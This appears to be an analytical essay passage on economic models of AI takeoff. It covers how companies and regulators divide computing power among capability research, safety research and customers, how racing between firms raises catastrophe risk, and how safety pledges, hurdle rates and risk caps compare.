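The model covers a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50 percent of computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Capability F rises from 0 to 1, safety knowledge S builds up, and together they determine the monthly hazard λ:

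dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

dS/dt = σ · (½ + ½ · √(s / 0.05))

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

Here x and s are the shares for capability and safety research, and K is total computing power, which doubles every six months. The term φ(F) grows tenfold over the period because better models speed up capability research. Halving the capability share delays the end of the period by only about four months, since the slower company has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage.

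The hazard has two parts. The first, h, builds up each month that a model of a given capability exists. The second, k, comes with each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. Safety knowledge reduces both. With σ at 0.086 a month, a year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

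Customers' services depend on the computing power they get and the quality of the models. Gan's main case sets a service budget, which allows customers to lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If all the computing power for extra safety work comes from customers at a constant rate, their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent and the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent.

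The regulator could take the next unit of computing power from capability research instead. That would reduce the hazard by 25 percent more, because slower progress gives safety research more time before each dangerous stage. But customers would also wait longer for better models, and for the computing power that capability research frees up when the period ends.

The cheaper source therefore depends on how much of the total customers can use afterwards:

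| Customers' share after completion | Hazard cut per unit of services lost, if customers pay | If capability research pays | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 | Equal |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

If customers will get 95 percent of the computing power at the end, they lose a lot with each month of delay, and it is better to take the safety share from them now. If they will stay at 45 percent because the released chips are unsuitable for serving them, they lose little from delay. Taking the safety share from either source causes the same loss when customers' later share is 63.5 percent.

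### Why the safety work should come early

A constant 14.8 percent safety share lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Changing the share over time lowers the probability to 51 percent at the same cost to customers. The best schedule Gan found puts more than a third of all computing power into safety at the start, then cuts the share in steps until it returns to 5 percent halfway through the capability scale. If the initial probability is 25 percent, a similar schedule lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, varying the share this way roughly halves the total hazard.

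Knowledge gained early protects against more of the hazard still to come. Diverting computing power from customers also costs less early on, because there is less of it and the models are worse. As computing power grows, the value of using a fixed share of it to serve customers rises by about 5.8 percent a month, before counting improvements in the models. Discounting at 3 percent a year lowers that monthly rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, so over a period this short, the discount rate barely affects when the safety work should happen.

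At this budget, a regulator who could also slow capability research would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point. With larger budgets, slowing research lowers the risk much more. If the budget allows customers to lose 69 percent of the period's services, the best schedule that leaves research alone gives a 30 percent risk. A schedule that also cuts research gives 21 percent, or 14.5 percent if customers can't use the computing power this frees.

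### What the numbers depend on

The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Gan used the same example to set σ, the productivity of safety research, so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. This assumes that safety research works rather well.

Gan also tested constant safety shares under other assumptions, leaving the underlying dangers unchanged. The last column shows the risk when customers pay for a 14.5 percent safety share:

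| Assumption about safety | Risk at full speed | Risk with more safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 58% |
| Research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87% | 77% |
| The danger continues after the period ends | 99.98% | 99.25% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive as the main case assumes, the extra work costs customers the same but achieves almost nothing. The main case also assumes that all danger stops at the end of the period, perhaps because an AI that is still under control by then helps to align its successors. Without that assumption, the 11.5 percent budget achieves very little.

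Another questionable assumption is that better models make capability research ten times as fast but do nothing to speed up safety research. This favours early safety work. Gan shows that waiting could become the better choice only if safety research grew more than 3.2 times as productive over the period. A tenfold rise, matching capability research, might be enough. The disagreement over whether donors should wait for cheaper AI labour also depends on how much AI speeds up safety research.

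The 63.5 percent threshold is also sensitive to assumptions. If services lose value faster as customers get more of them, it can rise to 240 percent, and then extra safety work should always come out of capability research. The same is true if research already takes more than 64 percent of computing power. Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its computing budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more went on research, internal use and free users, and Gan concludes from this that extra safety work should come out of capability research. That seems reasonable, although free users are also customers, and counting them might bring the research share below 64 percent.

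### How racing raises the bar

Gan's regulator controls a single company that has no aims of its own. Real companies worry that a rival will get ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same technology to ask how much one more month of delay would have to lower the cumulative hazard before a company accepted it. With N companies and a monthly discount rate r, the bar is

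N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

where κ measures how much an early arrival improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three companies that discount at 3 percent a year, the bar has these parts:

| Reason to refuse another month of delay | Points of cumulative hazard |
|---|---|
| Profits come later | 0.25 |
| Each company ignores the danger it creates for the other two | 0.50 |
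| A rival may win the market | 7.5 |
| Total | 8.3 |

If the three companies decided together, the bar would be 0.25 points, because one of them would win the prize whatever the pace. Racing raises it to 8.3 points, 33 times as high. Persuading each company to stop discounting altogether would lower it only to 7.5 points. Racing therefore probably explains more of the lack of safety work than short-sighted executives do.

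Gan calculated the 7.5 points rather than measuring them, by assuming that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research and setting κ at the value that would make them do so. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, which leads to some strange results. If the companies acted together, they would cut capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power and take 69 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75.

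Even in this joint decision, the companies would ignore most of the harm, since they would count only their own losses. They would also ignore what the public would lose by waiting longer for better models.

The model shows why a required safety share might reduce risk less than hoped. If every company must give 25 percent of its computing power to safety, each raises capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because safer AI makes speed less dangerous. The risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the companies also coordinated their speed. Raising capability research to 75 percent would leave no computing power for customers, which no real company would choose, so the actual response would surely be smaller.

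*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide fixed resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total, more of it goes to speed. When there are enough companies, they keep racing even though building advanced AI has a negative expected value for them.

Suppose a company's owners would lose 100 units in a catastrophe. If the company stays out of the race, its rivals carry on and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, so its expected loss is 40. If it joins, the chance rises to 45 percent, but it also has a one-in-four chance of winning a prize worth 60 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then about 37, so it joins. Yet even a company certain to win would expect to lose 12 units, and all of the companies would be better off if nobody raced. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the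 public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda says such companies race "because other firms are racing."

This could explain why executives warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep investing. It also means that limiting computing power can backfire, because when there are few companies, giving each more resources lets them spend more on safety, and the risk can fall.

### When companies would slow down by themselves

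*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and adjust their speed. A safety threshold rises steadily, and the danger begins when the more advanced company goes above it. Both companies race if the hazard is low, while the leader stops and waits for safety to catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each company expects of the other.

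The chance of disaster may have to be very high before restraint is more profitable than racing. Suppose that both companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race and by 5 percent if they stay level with the safety threshold. Racing then adds 5 percentage points of growth, so it is more profitable for both unless the chance of disaster is above 5 percent a year. The discount rate cancels out of this comparison, but it still affects whether a company keeps its word, because a patient company has more to lose if its rival responds to cheating by racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that lower discount rates and faster safety progress both favour restraint.

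At a hazard of 4 percent a year, a disaster is more likely than not within 20 years, yet racing would still be rational for these two companies because they count only their own profits. Anyone who also counted the lives lost would tell them to slow down at a much lower hazard.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its best models for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that cannot start again once they stop. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. According to the paper, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, though Amodei added that this would be very hard to enforce.

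The models differ on what one careful company can achieve. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down when a company credibly commits to more safety. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up depending on the size of the prize, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also make companies too slow, because each may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments.

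*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a two-player game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. Playing a game is very different from running a company, but the result suggests that a safety budget is most at risk when a company is behind its competitors.

### Hurdle rates, pledged shares and limits on risk

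A company could keep a single hurdle rate if it charged every project for the risk it adds and credited it for the risk it removes. A voluntary internal carbon price works the same way. At $3.4 billion for each one-in-a-million change in risk, the training method in the earlier example would fail the test and the safety project would easily pass. But engineers would have to estimate tiny probabilities for their own projects, and those who want a project approved have a reason to guess low.

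Reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety avoids the need for those estimates. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, Gan notes. A fixed share protects safety work from a bad quarter or an impatient executive. But it stays the same whether or not the next safety project is any good, and it gives staff a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, based on labels it described as best-effort.

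OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give its superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured shows how committing a fixed share to safety can fail. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised amount.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the pledged computing power would have become a smaller share of the company's total, because the pledge covered only what the company had secured by 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, 20 percent of today's total is only 1.25 percent of the total two years later. A pledge of 20 percent of whatever the company has each year would have been far more expensive.

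*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence that companies are minimising the "alignment tax", the time and computing power that safety takes from development. Such closures are weaker evidence than a missed pledge, because a company can close a team and move its members to similar work elsewhere.

A limit on risk works differently from a hurdle rate or a share. The AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's models and that the government cap it. A company above the cap couldn't proceed until its safety improved, which would give safety research a private return. If releasing a model is worth $200 million a month and $100 million of safety work brings approval a month sooner, the work earns 100 percent, so the company could fund it without lowering its usual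 40 percent hurdle rate.

The cap depends on the quality of the assessment, because companies will pay for whatever lowers the assessors' estimate of the danger, whether or not it lowers the danger itself. A company can relax a cap it set for itself when a rival pulls ahead, so a cap that binds every company should hold better. Companies might still do no more than a binding cap requires, and a minimum safety share would help fund research that no assessor has yet asked for.

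The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and independent audits. It doesn't set a share of resources for safety or a limit on speed. Auditors couldn't check such a share without records that companies don't yet keep. Anthropic, for example, says it plans and assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".
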